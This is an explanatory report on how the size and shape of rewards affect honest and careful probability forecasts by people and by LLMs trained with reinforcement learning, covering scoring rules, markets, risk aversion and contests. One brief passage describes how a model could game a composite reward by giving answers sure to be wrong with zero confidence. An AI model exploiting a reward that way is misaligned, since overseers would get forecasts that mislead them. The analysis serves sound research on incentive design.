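# Does the size of the reward matter for honest forecasts by people and trained models?

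## Forecasts, honesty and the size of a reward: the basic ideas

A probability forecast gives the chance of an event as a number between 0 and 1 or as a percentage. People make such forecasts for money, for points or for nothing, and developers now train large language models (LLMs, the programs behind AI chatbots) to make them too. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) gives this example question: will the official report of March 2026 show that US consumer prices rose by at least 4.0% over the year? Suppose three forecasters answer 70%. An economist types the number into a survey and receives $10. A trader on a betting site bets play money until the site's odds stand at 70%. A language model in training writes some reasoning and ends with 0.70, and a program later turns that number into a score and adjusts the model.

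All three answers are 70%, but the stakes are very different. It is not obvious that $10, a large amount of play money or a training score gives anyone good reason to trust that forecast.

### Scoring a forecast

A forecast of 70% that inflation will reach 4% allows for either outcome, so it isn't wrong if inflation stays lower. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) defines the forecast of an event as its probability given what the forecaster could know beforehand. Once the outcome is known, anyone can score the forecast. The usual measure is the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. If inflation reaches 4%, the forecast of 70% scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09. If it does not, the forecast scores (0.7 −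 0)² = 0.49. A forecast of 50% scores 0.25 either way.

Because the error is squared, a forecaster gets her best expected score by stating her true belief. An economist who believes the probability is 70% expects an average score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21 if she says so. If she says 90% to sound decisive, or hedges at 50%, she expects 0.25. No other report gives a lower expected score than 70%. A formula with this property is called a proper scoring rule. *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts* (2025) gives the strict version of the definition, in which the true belief is the only report that does best. Another common example is the logarithmic score, which depends on the logarithm of the probability given to what happened.

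We can learn little about a forecaster from one question, so researchers also look at calibration, which is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. If a well-calibrated forecaster gives each of 100 events a 70% chance, about 70 of them should happen. Turtel and colleagues measure how far forecasts are from perfect calibration by sorting them into ten bins. For each bin, they calculate the gap between the average forecast and the share of events that occurred. They then average the gaps, giving more weight to bins with more forecasts.

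A forecaster can be well calibrated without knowing anything about the individual questions. Turtel and colleagues tested their models on 965 news questions, and 28.5% of the events happened. Someone who answered 28.5% to every question would be perfectly calibrated, with a Brier score of about 0.20. The best of their trained models did better, scoring 0.165. The difference comes from telling likely events apart from unlikely ones, which takes information and thought.

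The forecaster who gives one answer to everything is honest but careless. Honesty here means reporting the probability one believes, and care means the effort put into forming an accurate belief before reporting it. An analyst is careful but not honest if she spends a week on the inflation question, arrives at 70%, and then writes 55% because a miss at 70% would be embarrassing. We can't assume that a language model has beliefs in the way we can with a person, so a model's honesty means reporting the probability supported by its other behaviour and by evidence from inside the network.

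### Three jobs for a reward

Someone who pays for forecasts may want people to take part, to put in effort, or to report what they believe. The same payment can serve one of these aims well and another not at all.

People must first be persuaded to take part, and a reward can help. The Social Science Prediction Platform's *About the Forecasting Panel* offers panelists $200 for six months if they complete at least 80% of the surveys, roughly 15 to 25 projects. This is a flat payment, meaning that it does not depend on accuracy. It keeps people on the panel but gives them no reason to prefer a good forecast to a quick one. Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2004), in *Prediction Markets*, report that Hewlett-Packard and Siemens also found it hard to get employees to trade in their internal betting markets, and had to give traders a starting portfolio or match their deposits.

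Many studies pay forecasters a flat fee plus an accuracy payment, which is larger for more accurate forecasts. *Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games* (2025) recruited 500 people online to forecast the results of its experiments. Each received $2.00 plus a bonus for every prediction that ranked in the top 40% for accuracy: $0.50 for the top tenth, and $0.15, $0.04 and $0.01 for the next three tenths. The median bonus was $1.88, so almost half of a typical forecaster's pay depended on accuracy.

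A bonus is meant to guard against two failures that Schlag, Tremewan and van der Weele (2014) discuss in *A Penny for Your Thoughts*, a survey of how economists measure beliefs. The first is a failure of care, since people who are tired or bored may click through the questions without effort. The second is a failure of honesty, since people may have a reason to misstate what they believe. For example, a participant who has just kept most of the money in a sharing game can make that look better by claiming to expect the same from everyone else. Schlag and his colleagues had found no direct evidence of such excuses, but thought the risk serious.

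Professional forecasters care about their reputations. *Peer Feedback and Forecast Revision* (2025) models an expert's payoff as the value of her reputation plus an amount β if her final forecast proves correct. If new evidence contradicts her first forecast, repeating that forecast may make her look more confident, even when the new evidence is the better guide. For a less able expert in that position, raising β weakens the temptation to repeat. The β needed to overcome that temptation must depend on how much reputation she stands to lose, so the size of a payment can matter for honesty whenever a forecaster has a reason to misreport.

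### Size and shape

A stake here means what a forecaster gains or loses depending on how accurate the forecast proves. An economist paid a flat fee has no stake, whether the fee is $10 or $10,000. The shape of a reward is the way it depends on accuracy, and a flat fee has the wrong shape to create a stake because it stays the same however accurate the forecast is.

The ProbabilityFootball contest shows the difference between a scoring rule's shape and its size. *Prediction Markets* (Servan-Schreiber, Wolfers and colleagues, 2004) describes how entrants stated the probability that a team would win and received 100 points minus 400 times the square of the probability they had given to the eventual loser. A forecast of 90% earned 96 points if the team won and lost 224 if the team was beaten. A 60% forecast earned 36 or lost 44, and a 50% forecast scored zero either way. This is the Brier score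 with its sign reversed, multiplied by 400 and shifted up by 100. The rule gets its shape from the square and its size from the multiplier of 400, which the organisers could have set at 4 or 40,000 instead.

Changing the size in this way leaves the rule proper because, as Schlag and colleagues state, multiplying a proper scoring rule by any positive number and adding any constant keeps it proper. A forecaster who wants only the highest average payout should therefore give the same answer for a cent a point as for a hundred dollars a point, though size can distort the reports of people who dislike risk. So in the simplest theory, the size of the reward doesn't affect honesty. It can still affect how much care a forecaster takes, since a cent a point may not be worth an evening of reading about inflation.

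Increasing the reward does not fix a scoring rule that encourages dishonest forecasts. If a contest pays $10 times the probability a forecaster gave to whatever happens, someone who believes an event is 70% likely expects $5.80 by saying 70% and $7.00 by saying 100%. Raising the $10 to $1,000 still makes 100% her best answer, and increases her expected gain from exaggerating from $1.20 to $120. The same problem appears in model training, where many runs give a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) points out that this is not a proper scoring rule and that models trained on it should come out overconfident.

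The shape of a reward can matter even among rules that all favour honesty. Turtel and colleagues trained the same model five times, each time with a different proper scoring rule, and the resulting forecasters differed somewhat. The average calibration gap was 0.043 after training with the logarithmic score and 0.095 with a rule that puts most of its weight on forecasts near 50%. They ran the full comparison only once per rule, so some of that difference may be due to chance. Still, an experiment that changes the size and the shape of a reward together cannot show which one caused the effect.

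### How a market turns bets into a probability

The trader in the opening case never has to state a probability. She trades what Wolfers and Zitzewitz call a winner-takes-all contract, a share that pays $1 if the event happens and nothing if it does not. If the share costs 60 cents and she believes the chance is 70%, she expects to gain 10 cents on each share, so she buys, which pushes the price up. Above 70 cents, she would expect to lose by buying more and could profit by selling. As *Prediction Market FAQ* explains, a trader wants neither to buy nor to sell only when the price matches the probability she believes, so this trader stops buying at 70 cents.

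On many markets, the price moves because an exchange matches buyers' offers with sellers'. On Manifold, a website where anyone can open a market on any question, a program will also trade with anyone and raises its price as people buy. In both cases, someone who learns something early can profit by trading on it, and their trades move the price. In the summer of 2003, a betting site offered a contract on whether John Poindexter, who worked at the US defence research agency DARPA, would be out of his job by the end of August. Wolfers and Zitzewitz write that the contract traded at around 40% until reports citing Pentagon insiders surfaced. Within minutes the price was near 80%, hours before most people had heard the news.

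Reading a market price as a probability requires some assumptions. One is that traders are roughly indifferent to risk, which Wolfers and Zitzewitz consider reasonable for small bets. They also note that the market's expectation may differ from the typical trader's. Unlike a payment to a single expert, a market combines opinions, giving more weight to traders who bet more.

Play-money markets work the same way as real-money ones, but the currency is worth little. A new Manifold user gets 1,000 units of "mana" free, and nobody can turn mana back into cash. Manifold says people take part for prestige and a sense of progress. Play money is a symbolic stake, meaning a reward with little or no monetary value, such as points or rank. The line between symbolic and monetary stakes is not sharp. NewsFutures, an older play-money exchange, let its richest players bid for a few real prizes worth hundreds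 of dollars. Real-money stakes can also be small. The Iowa Electronic Markets, which take bets on elections, limited each trader to $500.

The clearest difference real money makes is that losses can hurt, which gives traders a stronger reason to do research. But Servan-Schreiber and colleagues saw a possible advantage in play money. A rich person can bet heavily on a real-money exchange without being good at forecasting, whereas a play-money fortune has to come from a record of correct forecasts. That argument fits Manifold less well than it fitted NewsFutures, because Manifold users can buy mana and also earn it by recruiting friends.

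### What a language model can have at stake

For a language model the word "stake" has two meanings, and experiments on one say little about the other.

The first belongs to reinforcement learning, training that makes a model's higher-scored outputs more likely. Turtel and colleagues gave a model a question together with news from before a cutoff date, and the model produced eight separate answers, each ending in a probability. A program then looked up what had happened. In the Brier version of the training, each answer's reward was minus its Brier score. If inflation did reach 4%, an answer of 70% received a reward of −0.09. If the eight answers averaged −0.13, that answer was 0.04 better than the average, and the program adjusted the network to make answers like it more likely and answers below the average less likely. An answer of 95% would have scored even better on this question, so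 overclaiming can be rewarded on a single question. Over some 7,000 questions it is also punished, because many of the events never happen.

The reward in this procedure is a number used to calculate changes to the network. It is not given to the model, which need not have any information about it. The instructions in this case were to give "a well-calibrated forecast", with no mention of a score.

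The second kind of stake is a promise written in the prompt, the text that a user gives the model. For example, someone might add "You will receive $1,000 if your forecast is accurate" to the inflation question. The promise changes the model's input but does not adjust the network afterwards, whether or not the forecast is accurate, and usually nobody pays the money.

"Large" and "small" therefore mean different things for different forecasters. For the economist, $1,000 is large relative to her hourly wage, her savings and whatever else she cares about. In training, the closest equivalent to a pay rise is a higher reward scale, the constant that multiplies every reward in a training run. At a scale of 100, the rewards of −0.09 and −0.13 become −9 and −13. Whether this makes any difference depends on the training method, and some methods divide the constant back out. A higher scale does not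 make the model richer, and the reward does not compete with leisure as the economist's pay does.

When a reward has several parts, those parts can compete. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) trains a model to give both an answer and its confidence in that answer, and adds a Brier term for the confidence to the usual point for a correct answer. The size of one part relative to the others is its reward weight. This weight matters in a way that the overall scale may not, because a model could in principle earn a good Brier term by giving answers that are certain to be wrong and reporting zero confidence in them. The paper's reward avoids this because, among calibrated answers, the one most likely to be right earns the most. The expert's trade-off between accuracy and reputation resembles reward weight more closely than reward scale.

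In a prompt, $10 and $10 million differ by a few characters. Any effect of the larger sum must come from what the model learned in training about text that mentions such sums.

### What would count as enough

We therefore need evidence on whether raising a stake without changing its shape makes forecasts more honest or better informed, and by how much. A symbolic stake is enough for honesty if a larger one of the same shape would not bring reports closer to beliefs. It is enough for care if a larger one would not improve accuracy by an amount that matters to the forecasts' users. A small payment for accuracy can be enough for honesty but not for care.

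Care is easier to check than honesty, because anyone can compute Brier scores but nobody can look up what a person believed. Schlag and colleagues think the least bad way to test honesty is to give people the belief, by telling them the odds or showing them draws from a cage of coloured balls, and see whether they report the probability that follows. Even this test partly measures care when people have to work out the probability. They also recommend running the same scoring rule with both real and imaginary payoffs, because a rule may improve forecasts just by making the question clearer. That comparison is close to the one needed here, between points and money under a single formula.

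When a study compares small and large rewards, the higher pay may attract different people, so that a gain in accuracy comes from who took part rather than how hard they worked. Finding no difference doesn't show that the small rewards were enough unless the study was precise enough to detect a difference worth paying for.

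## Theory: how the size of a payment changes the best report and the effort worth making

Suppose a client pays an economist k(1 − (x − q)²) dollars for a forecast of whether inflation will reach 4%. Here q is the probability she reports, x is 1 if inflation reaches 4% and 0 if it does not, and k sets the size of the payment. She earns the full k if she was certain and right, nothing if she was certain and wrong, and three quarters of k if she said 50%. This is the Brier score turned into money. If she believes the probability is p, her expected payment is

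p × k(1 − (1 − q)²) + (1 − p) × k(1 − q²) = k[1 − p(1 − p) − (q − p)²].

Only the last term, (q − p)², depends on what she reports, and it is zero if she reports honestly. Her expected Brier score is then p(1 − p), which shrinks as her belief moves towards 0 or 1. Taking more care can lower this term by moving her belief in that way, and k multiplies both terms.

### The price of a misreport

A risk-neutral forecaster, meaning one who cares only about her average payment, does best by reporting honestly whatever the size of the payment, because (q − p)² in the formula is smallest at q = p for every k.

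A larger k does raise the average loss from misreporting, which is k(q − p)², but small misreports still cost very little because the gap between report and belief is squared. At k = $10, an economist who believes 80% and reports 90% loses ten cents on average. Rounding every forecast to the nearest 10% costs her at most two and a half cents a question. At k = $1,000, the ten-point exaggeration costs $10, which is still only 1% of the largest possible payment. Any other motive can easily outweigh losses this small.

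### Paying for an hour's work

Suppose the economist starts at 50%, and an hour with the price data would move her to 80% or 20% with equal chances. Before the hour, she expects a Brier score of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Afterwards, she expects 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 in either case, so the hour raises her expected payment by 0.09k. If she values her time at $20 an hour, she should study only if k is more than about $222. If k is $10, only someone who values the hour at less than 90 cents should study.

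Weaker evidence justifies the work only if the payment is much larger. If the same hour moved her forecast only to 60% or 40%, the gain would be 0.01k, and k would have to exceed $2,000. A smaller k is enough when one piece of research informs many questions, because she collects the gain on each of them. The same is true if she enjoys the work, which in this calculation amounts to a lower hourly wage.

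Forecasters usually decide how much research to do, not just whether to do any. Neyman, Noarov and Weinberg (2020), in *Binary Scoring Rules that Incentivize Precision*, study an expert who must forecast tomorrow's flip of a coin of unknown bias and can flip it today as often as she likes, at a cost of c per flip. She learns less from each flip than from the one before, and stops when the next would add less to her expected payment than it costs. Under the payment rule used here, she stops after roughly √(k p(1 − p)/c) flips, where p is the coin's true chance of heads. With a fair coin and flips at ten cents each, k = $40 leads her to make about 10 flips, and her estimate is typically off by about 16 percentage points. Halving that error takes 40 flips, which requires raising k to $640.

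In general, the error falls with the fourth root of the payment, so halving the error takes sixteen times the money. This result is exact only in the limit as the cost per flip approaches zero, but simulations by Neyman and colleagues suggest that it roughly holds at higher costs. A larger payment therefore always leads a forecaster like this to take more care, but with rapidly diminishing returns.

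The shape of the rule also matters. Neyman and colleagues compare rules that cost the same on average and find that the logarithmic rule gives an expected error about 7% lower than the quadratic (Brier) rule does. Because error falls only with the fourth root of the payment, an organiser using the quadratic rule would have to pay about a third more to match the logarithmic rule's accuracy.

The differences can be much larger when the organiser caps the payment. Li, Hartline and colleagues (2020), in *Optimization of Scoring Rules*, look for the proper rule that gives a forecaster the most reason to do one piece of research under such a cap. The best rule is a simple bet around the forecaster's starting belief. If the economist starts at 50%, the organiser pays her the full k when the outcome falls on the side she favoured and nothing otherwise. She expects 0.5k without the hour of study and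 0.8k with it. The hour is therefore worth 0.30k, instead of 0.09k under the quadratic rule, and she will do it once k passes $67. For the weaker evidence that moves her only to 60% or 40%, the bet needs k = $200 where the quadratic rule needs $2,000.

The drawback is that the bet pays the same for any report above 50%. Under this kind of rule, as Liu and Saona (2026) note in *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents*, a forecaster who believes 75% gets the same payments from saying 60%, 75% or 90%. The truth is one of her best reports, but she has no reason to prefer it. Li and colleagues point out that mixing in a little of a strictly proper rule breaks the tie. If the organiser puts 90% of the money on the bet and 10% on the quadratic rule, a maximum payment of $75 is enough to pay for the hour. But a ten-point misreport then costs the economist less than eight cents, compared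 with $2.22 under the pure quadratic rule at k = $222. With a limited budget, the rule that best encourages effort gives forecasters very little incentive to report their exact belief.

The bet also requires the organiser to know the forecaster's initial belief. Li and colleagues show that, in the worst case, an organiser who doesn't know this can improve on the quadratic rule by at most a constant factor, which they loosely bound at 32. *Optimal Scoring Rule Design under Partial Knowledge* (Chen and Yu, 2021) likewise finds situations in which the quadratic and logarithmic rules are the best for getting people to gather information. So no single rule is always best for encouraging effort, and the popular ones are reasonable choices for organisers who know little about their forecasters.

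*Optimal Forecasting Incentives* (Osband, 1989) addresses a question the results above leave open, which is how much care an organiser should pay for. The planner in Osband's model loses money when forecasts are poor and wants to minimise the total of those losses and the forecaster's pay, but can't check how expert the forecaster is or how hard she worked. The planner could offer a menu of contracts and let forecasters sort themselves by expertise, but Osband found that this tends to be worth much less than having forecasters compete.

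A betting market gives its traders a similar reason to study. At a price of 50 cents, a trader with $100 can buy 200 shares of either side. Without information, she can expect them to pay $100. After the hour of study that moves her to 80% or 20%, she can buy the better side and expect $160, so the hour is worth $60 to her. With $1,000, it would be worth $600. Siemroth (2014) models this reasoning formally in *Why prediction markets work*. In the model, traders with more money learn more and also move the price more, so a few wealthy traders can make it more accurate. Traders whose beliefs are close to the price gain most from research, because new evidence might change which side they buy. Those with extreme opinions don't do research because they don't expect it to change their minds. Wealth can also make the price less accurate if the richest traders start with the least accurate beliefs.

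### When the forecaster wants to be heard saying something else

So far the economist has had no reason to prefer one number to another except the payment. Now suppose that her employer sells inflation-protected bonds and likes high forecasts. Each extra percentage point she states earns her goodwill worth 20 cents, or s = $20 for the whole distance from 0 to 1. She now maximises sq − k(q − p)², leaving out the terms that she cannot affect by her report. Setting the slope to zero gives s − 2k(q − p) = 0, so her best report is

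q = p + s/(2k).

If she believes 80%, she reports 81% at k = $1,000 and 90% at k = $100. At k = $10 the formula gives a number above 100%, so she reports 100%.

Here the size of the payment matters for honesty, but only relative to s. To keep her report within one percentage point of the truth, k must be at least 50 times s. That means $1,000 if she gains 20 cents of goodwill per percentage point, and $250,000 if $5,000 of future income depends on her stated probability in the same way. A payment that keeps anonymous survey respondents honest may therefore have no visible effect on a bank's chief economist. In the model of expert reputation discussed earlier, pay for accuracy competes in the same way with the wish to look confident.

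Many people also dislike misreporting for its own sake. If that discomfort grows as h(q − p)², it adds to the payment's effect, and the shift shrinks to s/(2(k + h)). When h is large, reports are nearly honest even without payment (k = 0), and extra money changes little. A symbolic payment does almost nothing to keep reports honest if h is close to zero and s is not. The size of h cannot be derived from the theory.

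### Larger payments and risk aversion

Most people would rather have a sure $50 than an even chance of $100 or nothing. A proper scoring rule does not guarantee honest reports from such risk-averse forecasters. Liu and Saona give the example of an analyst who believes a project has a 75% chance of success and faces the payment rule above with k = $100. An honest report pays her $93.75 if the project succeeds and $43.75 if it fails, an average of $81.25. A report of 50% pays her $75 either way. If she dislikes risk enough, she will report 50% to get the certain $75.

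To see how the size of the payment enters, suppose the economist values money by its logarithm, so that each 1% change in her wealth matters equally to her. She has wealth w before the payment. Her best report maximises

p ln[w + k(1 − (1 − q)²)] + (1 − p) ln[w + k(1 − q²)].

Setting the derivative with respect to q to zero and cancelling 2k gives the first-order condition:

p(1 − q) / [w + k(1 − (1 − q)²)] = (1 − p)q / [w + k(1 − q²)].

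The left side is the benefit of a slightly higher report if inflation reaches 4%, and the right side is the loss if it doesn't. Each is divided by the wealth she would have in that case. When k is tiny compared with w, the two denominators are almost equal and the condition reduces to q = p. When k is large, a miss leaves her much poorer, so a dollar matters more to her and she moves her report towards 50% to protect herself.

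With wealth of $100 and a belief of 80%, her best report is about 80% at k = $1, 79% at $10, 75% at $100 and 70% at $1,000. At k = $1,000, an honest report would pay her $960 if the event happens and $360 if it doesn't, while her best report pays about $913 or $504. She gives up $9 on average to raise the worse payout by $144, which is a reasonable trade for someone with only $100.

Under log utility, only the ratio of k to w matters. For an economist with $100,000, the $1,000 payment has the same effect as a $1 payment to someone with $100, and it barely distorts her report. So this distortion should be negligible in most forecasting studies if people weigh a payment against everything they own. It could be large if they consider the payment by itself or compare it with the cash in their pockets.

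Armantier and Treich (2010), in *Eliciting Beliefs*, prove general versions of these results. They cover every differentiable proper scoring rule for a yes-or-no event and every risk-averse person who maximises expected utility. Write S₁(q) for the payment if the event happens, S₀(q) for the payment if it doesn't, and u′ for the value of an extra dollar. The first-order condition becomes p(1 − q)u′(S₁(q)) = (1 − p)q u′(S₀(q)). As long as the rule pays the same in both cases to someone who says 50%, three things follow:

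- Reports still rise with beliefs, so the ranking of events survives.
- Reports lie between the true belief and 50%, and someone who believes 50% says so.
- The more risk-averse of two people with the same belief reports closer to 50%.

Multiplying every payment has two opposing effects. It makes the forecaster richer, so she worries less about each dollar, but it also widens the gap between the good and the bad payout. Armantier and Treich show that the net effect depends on relative risk aversion, which measures how strongly a person avoids gambling a given percentage of what she has. Larger payments push reports further towards 50% if relative risk aversion rises with wealth, and bring them closer to the forecaster's true belief if it falls. If it is constant, the size of the payment doesn't change the report.

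The theorem assumes that the forecaster has no wealth apart from the payment (w = 0). Under log utility, relative risk aversion is then constant, k cancels out of the first-order condition, and an economist who believes an event is 80% likely reports just under 70% whether the payment is $1 or $1,000. If she also has $100, the size of the payment matters again, because small payments are minor compared with her wealth. Experimenters often pay small amounts in the hope that people will act as if they were risk-neutral. Armantier and Treich conclude that this doesn't work in general, though larger payments did pull reports further towards 50% in their experiment.

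### Forecasters who gain or lose from the event itself

A homeowner who is paid to forecast the chance of a flood also stands to lose money if the flood happens. If she is risk-neutral, this doesn't affect her report, since the report cannot change whether the river rises. Armantier and Treich prove that when a forecaster is risk-averse, a gain from the event lowers the probability she reports, and a loss raises it. A risk-averse homeowner therefore overstates the chance of a flood as a form of insurance, because the scoring rule then pays her more if the flood happens, when she'll need the money.

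Small payments don't solve this problem. Suppose she has $1,000 and log utility, and believes there is a 20% chance of a flood that would cost her half her money. Her best report is about 33% whether k is $100 or $1. Shrinking the payment removes the risk that the payment creates, but she still wants to insure against the flood.

A chance to bet on the event can hide her belief. Armantier and Treich consider a forecaster who can also place a bet that returns double her money if the event happens. Over a range of beliefs, her best report is 50%, because she responds to a stronger belief by betting more rather than by changing her report. If the bet returns four times her money, the constant report is 25%. The odds on the bet determine these reports, and raising k does not change them.

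An organiser who knew about the house or the bet might correct for it, but organisers often don't know. Armantier and Treich cite a result by Karni and Safra that no method can guarantee unbiased reports when the organiser cannot observe what the forecaster stands to gain or lose from the event.

### Paying in chances of a fixed prize

If the organiser knew exactly how a forecaster valued money, she could undo the effect of risk aversion by adjusting the payments so that their value to the forecaster, rather than their dollar amount, followed a proper scoring rule. She rarely knows this, and no fixed schedule of cash payments can suit everyone. Liu and Saona prove that, among people with the type of risk aversion they study, only one kind of informative rule stays proper however risk-averse the person is. It pays one amount if the outcome the forecaster considers likelier happens and a smaller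 amount if it doesn't, so it reveals only which side of 50% the forecaster's probability is on.

The remedy is to pay in chances of winning a prize. *The Binarized Scoring Rule of Belief Elicitation* (Hossain and Okui, 2009) sets out one version. The forecaster reports q, and once the outcome x is known, the organiser draws a random number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. The organiser pays a fixed prize if that number is larger than the squared error (x − q)², and a smaller prize or nothing otherwise. A squared error of 0.04 therefore gives a 96% chance of the fixed prize, and 0.64 gives a 36% chance.

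An economist who believes 80% and reports 80% wins with probability 0.8 × 0.96 + 0.2 × 0.36 = 84%. If she shades her report to 70%, she wins with probability 83%. She can receive only two amounts and prefers the larger, so she does best by making it as likely as possible, and nobody has to know how risk-averse she is. Hossain and Okui show that the method also works for some people who don't maximise expected utility, provided they treat chances as proper probabilities. They trace the idea to Roth and Malouf, who in 1979 suggested paying experimental subjects in lottery tickets, and to a 1987 scheme by Allen for yes-or-no events.

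The organiser can therefore raise the prize from $10 to $1,000 to pay for research without risk aversion pushing reports towards 50%. But for a given prize, the incentives are no stronger than under the cash rule. A ten-point misreport still lowers the chance of winning by one percentage point, which is worth ten cents when the prize is $10. The hour of study that moves the economist from 50% to 80% or 20% raises her chance of winning from 75% to 84%, the same gain of 0.09 as under the cash rule.

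Risk aversion can still limit how much effort a forecaster will make for a prize. Liu and Saona analyse a bet that pays a prize if the side the forecaster favours wins. In their example, research would move her estimate from 50% to either 75% or 25%. A risk-neutral forecaster would spend up to a quarter of the prize on that research. By their formula, a forecaster with exponential utility who values an even chance of $100 at about $41.50 would spend up to $26 for a $100 prize and up to about $100 for a $1,000 prize, but never more than $100 for any prize. Exponential utility probably exaggerates people's caution over very large sums, so this is an extreme case. Paying in chances of winning a prize wouldn't help here, because the bet already has only two payouts.

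Hossain and Okui acknowledge that the method also fails if the forecaster has her own stake in the event. It depends on people understanding or at least trusting it. In tests, Erkal, Gangadharan and Koh (2020) found more accurate reports under this method than under the quadratic rule, but Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson, in *Belief Elicitation*, found frequent misreporting when participants had clear information about the incentives.

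### Prizes for the top rank

Many forecasting contests give one prize to whoever scores best. Entrants then want to maximise their chance of coming first rather than their expected score, even if the organiser ranks them by a proper scoring rule.

In an example from *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021), two forecasters compete for a prize. The first believes an event has an 80% chance of happening, and the second believes it has a 90% chance. If both report honestly, the first wins only if the event doesn't happen, which she thinks has a 20% chance. If she instead reports anything above 90%, she wins if the event happens, which she thinks has an 80% chance. Exaggerating therefore raises her expected winnings from $20 to $80 if the prize is $100, and from $2,000 to $8,000 if it is $10,000. The larger prize doesn't change her best report,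 but it gives her more reason to work out what that report is.

Witkowski and colleagues prove that no contest that picks its winner without using chance can always make honesty strictly the best strategy. Such a contest has finitely many possible winners but infinitely many possible reports, so some different reports must lead to the same result. The prize also draws effort away from forecasting the events. The winner of a 2017 college basketball contest told Kaggle, the data science platform that ran it, that he had modelled what his competitors would submit as well as who would win the games.

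Rewards can tempt forecasters towards unusual predictions as well as towards certainty. *Incentive Problems With Current Forecasting Competitions* (2020) discusses a contest with one prize, in which entrants had to predict Joe Biden's margin in Georgia. Even if a close race was the most likely result, a forecast of a wide margin could have had a better chance of first place, because most entrants would predict a close race. *Rational Bias in Macroeconomic Forecasts* applies similar reasoning to professionals whose employers value both accuracy and the publicity that comes from being right. In its model, forecasters with the same information and incentives deliberately publish different forecasts.

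Forecasters often care about both accuracy pay and rank. *Probability Elicitation, Scoring Rules, and Competition Among Forecasters* (Lichtendahl and Winkler, 2007) models forecasters who receive a proper score and also want to beat a rival, and finds that they should typically exaggerate their probabilities towards 0 or 1. As with the economist whose employer liked high forecasts, the best report depends on the balance between the two motives. Raising only the accuracy payment should reduce this exaggeration, while raising the accuracy payment and the bonus for winning in proportion leaves a risk-neutral forecaster's best report unchanged.

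Paying people relative to their rivals does not have to cause this. *Elicitation of Probabilities Using Competitive Scoring Rules* (Kilgour and Gerchak, 2004) proposes paying each forecaster according to the difference between her own score and the average score of the others. She cannot change the others' scores, so her best strategy is still to maximise her own. Witkowski and colleagues use these differences to set each entrant's chance of winning a single prize in a lottery. With two entrants, the first wins with probability one half plus half the difference between their scores. In the example above, the forecaster who believes 80% has a 50.5% chance of winning if she is honest and a 49.4% chance if she says 95%.

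The lottery makes honesty the best strategy again but reduces each entrant's incentive. With n entrants, a forecaster's score is divided by n before it affects her chance of winning, so a prize of M dollars gives her the same incentive as a direct payment with k = M/n. A $10,000 prize with 1,000 entrants is equivalent to k = $10. For a risk-neutral entrant, a ten-point exaggeration then costs ten cents and the hour of study is worth 90 cents. When there are many events, Witkowski and colleagues suggest holding one lottery per event and giving the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. As the number of events grows, the chance that the most accurate forecaster wins approaches 100%. Honesty remains the best strategy in that version only if entrants believe that learning about one event would not change their forecasts for the others.

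## Laboratory experiments on pay and the quality of judgement

In the theory, the economist will spend an hour studying the price data if the payment is large enough, and the hour is assumed to improve her forecast. Experimenters can test that assumption by giving people problems with known answers, raising the pay, and checking first whether they work harder and then whether their answers improve.

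*The Effects of Financial Incentives in Experiments* (Camerer and Hogarth, 1999) reviews 74 experiments that varied how much people earned for performing well. Most often, higher pay had no effect on average performance. When it did, the change came disproportionately from paying something instead of nothing. Multiplying an existing payment by 2, 4 or 20 seldom produced a similar gain. Camerer and Hogarth informally tallied results from studies they knew about and from every relevant article in four leading economics journals between 1990 and 1998. This method can miss small benefits if the individual experiments were too small to detect them.

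### Skill and effort

Camerer and Hogarth explain the mixed results by borrowing from the economics of production, treating mental effort as labour and skills, rules of thumb and experience as capital. Pay can increase effort within minutes, but useful skills take days or years to build, so they barely change during an experiment lasting an hour or two. Extra effort then helps only if people already have the skills the task needs and still have room to improve.

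Memory tasks often meet those conditions. In an experiment by Libby and Lipe, people studied 28 checks that an auditor might look for in a company. Some received a flat fee, while others earned ten cents for each item they remembered and had a chance of a $5 bonus. The second group worked about three minutes longer and recalled 12.0 items, compared with 9.8 for the flat-fee group. The extra effort made little difference when people only had to recognise the items on a list, with scores of 16.3 and 15.8.

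Ashton's 1990 experiment comes closer to forecasting. Participants predicted companies' bond ratings from three financial measures, and in some groups the two best of 51 won about $121 each. The prizes raised the average number of correct ratings from 4.64 to 5.58. In groups that also had a decision aid, a score that helped to predict each rating, the prizes lowered the average from 6.38 to 6.04. So unpaid people with the aid did better than people who competed for prizes without it.

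Arkes, Dawes and Christensen asked people to predict which students had won honours. They gave participants a simple formula that was right 70% of the time and warned them that it was hard to beat. Participants who earned money for accuracy tended to abandon the formula, and did slightly worse than those who earned nothing. Their extra effort apparently went into second-guessing the formula. A well-paid forecaster with a reliable statistical model could make the same mistake.

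The scoring formula can also determine whether pay helps. Hogarth, Gibbs and colleagues had people learn by trial and error to predict an outcome from two clues. Paying the same rate, about a cent a point, improved accuracy when the penalties for errors were light and reduced it when they were heavy. According to Camerer and Hogarth, the heavy penalties led people to experiment more, which lowered their scores.

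Higher pay often makes answers less scattered even when their average stays the same, probably because fewer people give thoughtless, extreme answers. In an experiment by Irwin, McKee and colleagues, raising the cost of a mistake left the average value people stated for an item unchanged but halved the standard deviation.

Less scatter makes individual forecasts more accurate on average. The average squared distance between reports and the right probability equals the square of the average error plus the variance of the reports. If forecasters' reports centre correctly on 80% with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, the scatter adds 0.01 to the expected Brier score of a single forecast. Halving the standard deviation removes three quarters of that. A client who relies on one forecaster gets the full benefit, but one who averages 100 independent forecasts gains almost nothing, because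 averaging has already cancelled most of the scatter.

### A month's income for a right answer

Economists have often argued that people would reason properly if enough money depended on it. Enke, Gneezy and colleagues tested this in *Cognitive Biases* in 2019 with 1,236 students in Nairobi, where a research budget could pay for rewards that were very large relative to local incomes. Every student received about $4.50 for turning up and answered two questions with no bonus. The students learned only afterwards that they could earn a bonus on the next two questions, one of which would count for payment. Each session was randomly assigned a bonus of either $1.30 or $130 for a correct answer. The larger bonus was 108% of the median student's monthly income.

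The questions came from four well-known tests of faulty reasoning:

- Base-rate neglect is the habit of ignoring how common something is when interpreting evidence about it.
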